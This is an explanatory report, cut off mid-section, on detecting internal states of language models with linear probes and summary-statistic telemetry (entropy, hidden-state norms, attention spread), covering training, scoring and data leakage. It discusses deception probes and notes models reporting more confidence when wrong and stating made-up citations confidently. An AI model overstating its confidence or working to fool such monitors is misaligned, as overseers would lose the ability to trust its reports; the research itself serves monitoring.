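# Linear probes and summary-statistic telemetry: two ways to detect internal states in language models

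## What is being read, and the two ways of reading it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one and repeats. To compute those probabilities, it first computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. Linear probes and summary-statistic telemetry both use these numbers to detect the model's internal state, for instance whether the answer it is giving is wrong. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from examples whose state they already know. Summary-statistic telemetry reduces the activations to a fixed set of measurements, such as how large they are or how evenly the probabilities are spread, and infers the state from those.

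The reason to look at a language model's activations is that its text is a poor guide to its internal states. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that models state recalled facts, inferences and guesses in the same fluent prose. Whether activations are a better guide is an empirical question, and the paper treats internal signals of instability as hypotheses, not validated diagnostics.

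### From tokens to a prediction

Almost all of today's language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words, punctuation marks or fragments of words). *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. For each token, the model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers whose values it learned in training.

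These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text.

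Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what was there:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention part and $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward part. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. A model with $L$ layers therefore has $L+1$ hidden states per token, counting the one before the first layer.

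After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, and output confidence is usually the highest of them.

Attention weights can also be read. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel, and for every token, each head assigns a weight to that token and to all the earlier ones. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so they show how the head divided its attention across the text so far.

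Nearly everything that follows relies on hidden states, attention weights and logits. The Bau Lab's *Transformer Stages* describes models with hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If such a model has 32 layers, a single token produces 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers in the residual stream alone. These numbers can be collected after the model has written its answer. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so, as *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) explains, one more pass over the finished text reproduces the internal state at every step of the writing.

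### States defined by labels

The literature uses "state" to mean two kinds of thing. An epistemic state is what the activations encode about truth or about the model's own knowledge or uncertainty. A cognitive state is a mode of processing, such as deceiving, suspecting a test or reasoning by analogy. Both terms are useful only once someone attaches a label that can be checked.

For epistemic states, the label is often whether the answer was wrong. *No Answer Needed* uses this label in an unusually strict test. Its probe receives the hidden state after the model has read the question but before it has produced any answer, and must predict whether that answer will be correct. For cognitive states, the label usually comes from the prompt. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built one of their two training sets from contrasting instructions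 to be honest or deceptive. A forum post, *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, told a small model to reason in one of several styles, such as analogy or Socratic questioning, and used the instruction as the label.

A detector is only tested against such a label. A deception probe that scores perfectly on the first kind of data separates passes in which a prompt told the model to lie from passes in which a prompt told it to be honest. Showing that the model is deceiving requires further evidence. A model may not even do what its prompt asks. The forum post tested such a case by giving the model a system prompt that called for Socratic reasoning and a user message that told it to write linearly instead. The model followed the user message, and the measurements separated the resulting passes from ordinary linear ones with only 50% accuracy, which is chance.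 In this case the measurements seem to have reflected what the model did rather than the unused instruction, though the experiment covers only one model of 3 billion parameters and small samples.

Some work uses no outside label. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) assigns each token a "dominant cognitive state" by converting its hidden state into logits and checking which of three word lists contains the word with the highest logit. The rule is clear, but it also defines the state, so there is no separate fact that could make the label right or wrong. *Noesis Tension* (Jones, 2026) sorts activation statistics into regimes with names like "confident_hallucination_lite" and reports that the core categories stay stable across three models. This stability does not establish that a pass classified as "confident_hallucination_lite" contains a hallucination.

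Detecting these states doesn't establish whether the model experiences anything. The label "uncertain" marks a measurable difference between passes, and a detector could match it perfectly whether or not the model has experiences. The forum post explicitly sets aside phenomenological experience and treats its modes, which it calls "scaffolding", only as an experimental variable.

### One wrong answer, read twice

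Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it is about to answer "Sydney". The logits are 5.0 for Sydney, 2.6 for Canberra and 1.2 for Melbourne, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so the model's output confidence is 90% even though its answer is wrong.

Confident errors are a common kind of failure. *HaluNet* (2025), a hallucination detector for question answering, is based on the observation that an answer can be fluent and confident but lack factual support. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, likewise treats confident errors as the problem that activation monitoring has to solve.

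A probe measures where the hidden state lies along a learned direction. It multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The weights $w$ come from training on many earlier answers marked right or wrong, and $b$ is a constant that shifts the score. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and $s$ measures how far along that direction this hidden state lies. If the hidden states for wrong answers tend to lie toward one end, the Sydney answer may get a high score for "wrong" however confident the output is.

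Why would the hidden state hold anything that the output does not show? One reason to think it can comes from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026). On trials of one synthetic task where the model had output the wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final-layer residual stream picked out the correct one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. The right value was still there to be read. (That the model had it "present but not used", as the paper puts it, is an interpretation. A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's own computation.)

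Telemetry measures how large, spread out or uncertain the computation was. The best-known measurement is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one option and highest when every option is equally likely. For the Sydney answer, it is about 0.38 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 1.10 for an even split between the three cities. By this measure the prediction was fairly confident, so output entropy alone would not flag the error. Other measurements include the norm of the hidden state, which is its length as a vector, and how widely the attention weights spread over the text.

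These other measurements need interpreting, and much of the trouble starts there. Zhang, Ding and colleagues, in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, read the norm as a signal of reasoning intensity. *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures* (2026) takes the mean activation to indicate "processing intensity" and attention entropy to measure "computational complexity". The papers compute a length, an average and an entropy, and their claims about what these quantities correlate with are hypotheses.

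Two hallucination detectors rest on opposite hypotheses about widely spread attention. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) treats it as a warning sign, on the reasoning that diffuse attention means unclear evidence. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) treats it as reassuring, on the reasoning that faithful reading spreads attention broadly over the source document. They could both be right in their own settings, since the second paper is about text that is supposed to stick to a source. If so, the meaning of the statistic depends on the task, and anyone using it first has to find out whether wide spread indicates hallucination or faithful reading on that task.

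Telemetry can involve a trained classifier, just as probing does. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* builds a list of measurements that comes to 2,131 for a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. That is too many to read by eye, so methods of this size train a classifier on the measurements. The two approaches differ in what the classifier receives. A probe receives the hidden state itself and can use any direction in it. Telemetry fixes its measurements before anyone has looked at a label, so its classifier can't use information that those measurements leave out.

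Linear probes and summary statistics also overlap, because a direction in the hidden state can simply track confidence or the size of the activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025), which studied whether activations encode how recently a model learned something, therefore computed six statistics of each activation vector and seven of the logits as controls for its probe. Carmichael found that controls for confidence accounted for an average of 57.7% of the raw probe signal across 13 models.

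### The word "telemetry"

The word "telemetry" comes from the Greek for measuring at a distance. OpenObserve's *What is Telemetry?* (2026) traces its use in software to aerospace, where engineers on the ground had to understand a spacecraft they could not inspect. In software, it means data that describes what a system is doing. O'Reilly's *The State of Modern Observability* already calls the term overloaded, and its use with language models has added more meanings.

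Most telemetry about language models does not measure activations. Real Python's *LLM observability* lists token counts, latencies, errors and costs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used standard, specifies how a program should record its calls to a model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses "telemetry" for 43 to 60 numbers per step of an AI agent's work, some about how surprising its tokens were and others about delays and tool failures. *RouteScan* (2026) uses it for the load on the graphics processor, from which the method infers which of a model's specialised sub-networks handled the text.

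The narrower use of "telemetry", for measurements of the forward pass itself, is recent. *EEG for LLMs* (2026) proposed a "telemetry layer" that records uncertainty, surprisal and sparse layer summaries while a model writes. Jones had used "cognitive telemetry" in a paper the month before. Many others compute similar quantities without using the word. For example, *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) tracks entropy through the intermediate layers. This report uses "summary-statistic telemetry", or "telemetry" for short, as a descriptive label for all these methods.

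A few methods have features of both probes and telemetry. In *Lingtai*, Chen (2026) compares each hidden state with a bank of named concepts (161 for computer code) and then summarises the similarities in single numbers, such as their variance. The named concepts make the method a little like a set of probes, but it belongs with telemetry because the bank was assembled without labelled examples. Chen found that the variance correlated with the model's uncertainty, but found no evidence that it gave a stable signal of correctness.

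### Scoring a detector

Both methods end in a score, and the usual way to grade a score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve; some papers write AUC). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Take five trivia answers and a detector that is supposed to give wrong answers high scores:

| Answer | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
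| A | wrong | 0.9 |
| B | right | 0.7 |
| C | wrong | 0.4 |
| D | right | 0.3 |
| E | right | 0.2 |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three right ones gives six pairs. A scores higher than all three right answers, and C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1.0, and guessing gets 0.5 on average.

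AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score would not change it, and neither would doubling the number of right answers, provided the new ones scored like the old. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing a probe with an entropy, because their scales are unrelated. But it doesn't show where to set the threshold for flagging an answer, which a user would care about. Catching both wrong answers in the table requires flagging every score of 0.4 or higher, which also flags B, a right answer.

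An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks cases in the wrong order more often than the right one. *EEG for LLMs* found this on real data when it tested whether entropy early in an answer predicts failure, across three families of models. The AUROC ran from 0.61 to 0.74 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 0.35 to 0.75 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. At 0.35, a randomly chosen failure has lower entropy than a randomly chosen success roughly two times out of three. This is the Sydney problem across a whole dataset, and in that case flagging low-entropy answers would have detected failures better than flagging high-entropy ones.

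### Who can take the measurements

A probe needs a model's hidden states. Telemetry can use hidden states, attention weights or logits, though logits are enough only for output entropy. Neither method works on a service that returns only text. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) lists "white-box access" as a requirement for monitoring a model's internals.

Anyone who runs the model can read its internal values with only a modest slowdown. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies these values out while the model runs. The tool slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8% and moderate online serving by about 6%. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention do not expose attention weights, however, and Yu and colleagues note that reading them would require changes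 to the low-level code. Telemetry that relies on attention spread is therefore harder to deploy than a probe on the residual stream, despite its simplicity.

Published tests mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* gives this as a reason for choosing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized model. To check text written by a closed model, researchers can have an open-weight model read it and run the detector on the open-weight model's activations. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* uses this method, which can catch a bad answer. But the detector measures the internal state of the model that reads the text, not the model that wrote it.

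## How a linear probe is trained

Linear probes predate today's language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained them on image classifiers. They used one probe per layer to measure how well a weighted sum of that layer's activations could predict what was in the picture. They compared probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many points at once. Like a thermometer, a probe shouldn't change what it measures, so training adjusts only the probe's weights and keeps the network's weights fixed.

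The procedure for language models is much the same. For example, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes on 18 language models to detect incorrect tool calls. A tool call is structured text that a model generates to have another program do something.

### Labels and contrasting examples

A probe learns whatever separates examples with one label from examples with the other, so the choice of examples determines what it measures. Yeats and colleagues gave each model 750 requests and used an automatic checker to sort the resulting calls into correct calls and six kinds of error, such as a missing parameter or a plausible but wrong value. They labeled all six kinds "incorrect". They used 70% of the calls (525) for training and kept the rest for testing.

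The labels in a probe's training data can correlate with a property other than the one the probe is meant to detect. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built true and false statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". The probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to these statements correlated strongly with their truth (r = 0.85), so a probe trained on them might detect likely text instead of true text. For the negated versions ("is not in"), the correlation was −0.63. Mixing the two sets makes probability a poor guide to the label, and probes trained on the mixture did better on other datasets.

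Paired examples apply the same idea more tightly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if every example of a behaviour has a partner that differs only in that behaviour, subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels whatever the partners share.

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on errors that a model had made itself and on errors edited in by hand, which are quicker to produce. They found that probes trained on the edited errors generalised poorly to the model's own. Their labels were unusually fine-grained. Three annotators marked the smallest stretch of text that would need changing, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them had marked it.

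Labels for what a model knows have to come from the model's own answers, and they can end up measuring something other than knowledge. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) collected six answers to each of 4,000 trivia questions and labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six was correct. The models could also reply "I don't know", and these abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the "unknown" class. A probe trained on these labels therefore mostly detects questions that the model will decline to answer.

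### Which hidden states to collect

Researchers then run the frozen model on every example and save its hidden states. Yeats and colleagues saved one vector at every fifth layer, always from the last token of the tool call. They generated the calls with fast software that exposed only the final layer, then passed the finished text through slower software that exposed every layer.

The token position determines what the probe can be used for. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicts an error before the model answers, as in *No Answer Needed*, while a probe at the end of the answer detects an error the model has already made. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tested both positions for detecting wrong answers.

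Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to find which position to read in a statement. They ran a model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and copied its hidden states, one at a time, into a run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Copying the states at the end of the sentence pushed the model toward calling the false statement true. They then read the hidden state at the full stop, because the state at the last word sometimes reflected mostly the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

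Small mistakes in the input, such as an accidentally duplicated start-of-text token, can also change a probe's result (Yen, 2026, *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*).

### Pooling over many tokens

A single position may miss something that happened in the middle of a long answer. Pooling combines all the tokens into one score. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$ of $T$, the common choices are:

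$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} w \cdot h_t \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_t \, w \cdot h_t \qquad s_{\text{attention}} = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(w \cdot h_t)$$

In an attention probe, the weights $\alpha_t$ are the softmax of $q \cdot h_t$ over the tokens, where $q$ is a second learned vector. Training therefore determines how much weight each token gets as well as what the probe detects in it.

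If one token in a 100-token answer scores 10 and the others score 0, the mean is 0.1 and the maximum is 10. If $q \cdot h_t$ is 5 at the high-scoring token and 0 elsewhere, that token gets 60% of the attention and the pooled score is 6. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same token would get about 1.5% of the attention, and the pooled score would fall to 0.15.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that attention probes raised too many alarms on long contexts. It replaces the softmax with a hard maximum, which also avoids the dilution in the example above. A less extreme option is to average the scores in a sliding window and take the highest average, so that a single outlier token can't set off the alarm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes this design.

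"Max pooling" has two meanings in this literature. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* takes the highest token score, as in the formula. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the highest value of each coordinate separately, so the resulting vector may not match the vector of any token in the text.

No pooling method works best in every case. The research group EleutherAI found that averaging worked better than using the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Its attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging on the first collection but had no clear advantage over the last token on the second. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which scored company-related text, got its best results from the last token on environmental content and from max pooling on social and governance content.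 It therefore makes sense to choose the pooling method on validation data, as with other settings.

### Fitting the weights

The coordinates of a hidden state can have very different scales, so most recipes first standardise them by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training examples alone and then stay fixed.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum into a probability:

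$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the rest. The first part punishes confident mistakes. For an example with the property, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. As Alain and Bengio note, this is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

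The second part, the regularisation penalty, keeps the weights small. It is needed because hidden states have so many coordinates. With 4,096 weights and 525 training examples, some direction will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, and researchers use control tasks with meaningless labels to check for this problem.

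*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* sets the penalty strength to $\lambda = 10$, a value copied from the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tries eight values, from 0.0001 to 1,000, and picks one by cross-validation, which means training on some parts of the data and scoring on another part, in rotation.

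### Four points and several directions

The simplest alternative to logistic regression for finding a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of one class from that of the other. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, with true statements at (2, 1) and (3, 0) and false ones at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The averages are (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so the direction is (2, 0).

Multiplying each point by this direction gives scores of 4 and 6 for the true statements and 0 and 2 for the false ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) sets the threshold midway between the average scores of the two classes. Here the averages are 5 and 1, so the threshold is 3. A new state at (2.2, 0.9) scores 4.4, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as true.

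This direction ignores the second coordinate, because that coordinate has the same average in both classes. But the second coordinate is useful because, within each class, it goes down by one whenever the first goes up by one. Adding the two cancels that variation, so the sum is 3 for both true statements and 1 for both false ones. The direction (1, 1) therefore separates the classes with no spread within either.

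Linear discriminant analysis finds such directions by correcting the difference of means for the covariance:

$$w \propto (\Sigma_W + \gamma I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class averages, and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the coordinates vary together among examples with the same label. $I$ is the identity matrix. The constant $\gamma$ makes the inverse possible when there are fewer examples than coordinates, and it also controls the strength of the correction. For the four points,

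$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

A very large $\gamma$ leaves the direction at (1, 0), $\gamma = 0.25$ tilts it to (2, 1), and a tiny $\gamma$ brings it close to (1, 1). Logistic regression with a weak penalty also gives a direction near (1, 1), because the gap between the classes is widest in that direction.

The tilt changes how some states are classified. A state at (1.4, 1.2) scores 2.8 on the difference of means, just under the threshold of 3, so that probe classifies it as false. The tilted probe classifies the same state as true because its coordinates sum to 2.6, well above the midpoint of 2.

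Marks and Tegmark see this tilt as a weakness of logistic regression. Suppose the model stores truth along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature varies along (1, −1). Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from (1, 0) to cancel the unrelated feature. That direction classifies better but is a worse estimate of where the model stores truth.

A nuisance that is correlated with the label does more damage. Suppose we add a third coordinate that is high when a statement is about a famous city, and it is 2 for both true statements and 0 for both false ones. The difference of means becomes (2, 0, 2) and the threshold becomes 5. If the state that scored 4.4 before is about an obscure city and has 0 in the third coordinate, it still scores 4.4, but the probe now classifies it as false. The covariance correction makes this worse. The third coordinate doesn't vary within either class, so it looks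 like a clean signal and gets more weight. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the direction becomes (2, 1, 3). The fix is to include true statements about obscure cities and false ones about famous cities in the training data.

With real hidden states, the choice of direction can matter a great deal. Sadeghi and Becker varied $\gamma$ on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with truthfulness and sentiment as the labels. The best directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, with $\gamma$ close to the average within-class variance per coordinate (0.25 in the toy example). The plain difference of means had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89.

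The methods agree in some special cases that hidden states rarely satisfy. If the examples in each class spread equally in every direction, the correction changes nothing. If both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance and the data are unlimited, logistic regression and the corrected difference give the same direction.

The ranking reverses for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. On truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B. They measured steering on a scale where 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. For probes trained on the city statements, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic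 regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the gap may depend on the model. The corrected direction is still a good choice for anyone who only wants to detect a state.

When a state comes in degrees, the labels can too. If a model answers a question correctly in seven of ten attempts, the label could be 0.7 instead of "knows" or "doesn't know". Linear regression then replaces logistic regression and minimises the squared error $(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2$ plus the same kind of penalty. Ordinary least squares gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis when there are only two label values, but the direction can differ with graded labels because the regression also has to fit the intermediate values.

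### Choosing the layer and the threshold

Training one probe per layer gives about 32 probes for a 32-layer model, and researchers have to choose one. The standard method fits the weights on a training set, chooses the layer on a validation set, and tests the chosen probe on a third set. Mrykhin and Malykh divided the TriviaQA questions into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 17,944 for testing.

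The best layer for their probes tended to lie between the middle and the end of the network. For answers that the model had already written, the median best layer across three datasets was 19 of 28 in the smallest Qwen3 model they tested, 25 of 36 in the middle one and 57 of 64 in the largest. Yeats and colleagues' probes also peaked in the middle to late layers. In the 50-layer image classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, by contrast, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 0.94 at the first block they measured to 0.31 at the last, but those probes predicted the same label that the network had been trained to output.

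Another approach is to fix the layer in advance. Sadeghi and Becker used a layer 44% of the way through each model, and a later sweep showed that its AUROC, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's. A layer that does better on validation data can also do worse on a different task. Yen trained probes to detect conflicts between a model's memory and the text in its context. The layer 20 probe had higher held-out accuracy than the layer 28 probe (0.88 against 0.82) but a much lower AUROC on a related task (0.63 against 0.98).

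The last choice is the threshold. The midpoint between class averages is simple, but it doesn't account for which mistakes are worse. A user who can tolerate false alarms on 10% of correct answers can instead set the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores for correct answers in held-out data. Sadeghi and Becker used this rule to decide which questions to steer.

A 50% threshold is a poor default because the probe's probabilities depend on how common errors were in training. If half the training examples were errors, a probability of 0.5 means the evidence fits a right answer and a wrong one equally well. If only 5% of answers are wrong in use, the same evidence means a 5% chance of an error.

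### How information leaks into the test

A test score should show how well the probe works on new examples. It doesn't if information about the test examples was used to train the probe or was available to the person training it.

The most common leak comes from splitting related examples. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) considers ten answers to each question, with each answer assigned to the training set with a probability of 75%. The chance that a question has answers in both sets is

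$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944$$

If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can use features that identify the question to predict how the model tends to do on it. Putting all the answers to a question in the same set removes this shortcut.

Different questions about the same person can also leak information between the training and test sets, making a mediocre detector look strong. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested a small neural-network probe on questions about scientists. The AUROC was 0.730 when all questions about a person stayed on one side of the split and 0.904 when they could fall on both sides.

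The effect isn't always so large. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) repeated its evaluation with all variants of a problem kept together, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.003 in each of five models. Leaks can even lower a score. Yen's examples came in pairs with nearly identical text and opposite labels, and a random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. At layer 8, the probe gave test examples the label of their near-copies, and its accuracy was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping the pairs together raised it to 0.56.

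Choosing the layer on the test data is a subtler leak. Suppose 33 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the small test set puts each measured value off by about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the best measured value would be about 0.74 on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but the bias is always upward. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports the AUROC of the best layer for each model and dataset. That figure avoids this bias only if the layer was chosen on separate data.

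The same goes for the penalty, the pooling method and the token position. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation helps. An inner rotation chooses the settings, and an outer rotation scores the result on examples not used in that choice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* chooses its penalty this way.

### Why a weighted sum might be enough

According to the linear representation hypothesis, linear probes work because language models encode many features as directions in activation space. This is a little surprising, since a transformer is a deep, nonlinear system and there is no obvious reason for a feature such as "this answer is wrong" to be detectable with a weighted sum of activations.

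Alain and Bengio gave an early reason to expect linear structure in a network's activations. A network's layers can't add information about the input, but they can make that information easier to use. Because the last step of a classifier is linear, training pushes the last hidden layer to produce activations that a linear classifier can use. They regarded linear structure in earlier layers as a by-product of this training.

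Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of transformers makes linear structure necessary. Their argument starts from the fact that important parts of the model read the residual stream by multiplying it by a fixed matrix $W$. These include the final matrix that produces the logits and the part of each attention head that carries content between tokens. Suppose that some weighted sum of the output, with weights $\phi$, recovers a feature in every context. Then

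$$\phi \cdot (W h) = (W^{\top}\phi) \cdot h = w_f \cdot h$$

so the same feature is also a weighted sum of the hidden state, with the fixed weights $w_f$. Two contexts that share the feature's value must give the same $w_f \cdot h$, however different they are otherwise. A direction that works in one context therefore works in all of them.

The algebra is sound, but the theorem shows only that a feature has a fixed direction if a linear readout can already recover it. It doesn't show that a linear readout can recover truth, uncertainty or deception. Saurez and colleagues also say that features which act through nonlinear parts of the model, such as the mechanism that determines where attention goes, may not follow the rule.

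In their experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. (Guessing would give about 1%.) In some training runs the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. So a linear probe can miss much of the information that a model's own nonlinear output uses. However, this was a tiny model trained on one task, and ordinary language models have a linear output.

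They also used the hidden state of a word such as "France" as a direction for classifying phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower", without any training examples. In LLaMA3-8B, this method picked the correct country out of five 83% of the time. However, that is the accuracy of the best of the model's 1,024 attention heads, so it has the same selection problem as reporting the best layer, unless they chose the head using separate data.

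A more direct test is whether a nonlinear probe does better. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compared linear probes with small neural networks in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. On one dataset every probe scored at least 0.997, which left almost no room to improve. The TruthfulQA results are better evidence, because the best probes scored 0.904 to 0.925 and the nonlinear probes still barely improved on the linear ones.

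A hidden state may not contain all the information the frozen model could provide. Mrykhin and Malykh inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trained them together with a linear probe. On TriviaQA with the largest Qwen3 model, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868. The inserted vectors change the computation, so the improved probe no longer reads the state the model was in when it answered.

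## How summary-statistic telemetry is computed

Telemetry computes a statistic using a formula chosen in advance, whereas a probe learns its weights from labelled examples. The formula may measure the output distribution, the hidden states, the attention weights, or how any of these change across layers and tokens. Labels, if used at all, come in later to help decide what a high or low value means.

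### Output statistics

The simplest measurements use only the next-token distribution. If $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities, then

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v \qquad \text{surprisal} = -\log p_{\text{written}} \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

Surprisal measures how unlikely the token was that the model actually wrote. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens it could have written, weighted by their probabilities. The top probability, $p_{(1)}$, is the output confidence. Here are three distributions over three tokens:

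| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Top probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

By all three statistics, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) is a surer prediction than (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), whose entropy is close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. The statistics rank (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) differently. It has the lowest entropy in the table because one token has almost no probability, but the smallest margin because the other two are almost tied.

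Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, used the entropy of each token to decide which answers to check. Across four model families, entropy had a pooled AUROC of 0.757. When only 10%, 20% or 30% of answers could be checked, it outperformed text-only methods by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. The models' self-reported confidence had AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, which means they tended to report more confidence when they were wrong.

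Mason and Anand argue that entropy does better because training can make a model sound confident without making it right, whereas a model under standard training can't adjust its entropy separately from correctness. In their own results, however, the models produced made-up citations with more confidence than real ones, which reversed the entropy signal.

### The size of a hidden state

The most common activation statistic is the norm of the hidden state:

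$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues make an ambitious claim for it, that it tracks how intensively a model is reasoning. For comparison, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction and $z_i$ is its strength. The researchers had each model answer questions with and without written-out reasoning. In each layer, they picked the directions whose strength rose most when the model reasoned and called them reasoning features.

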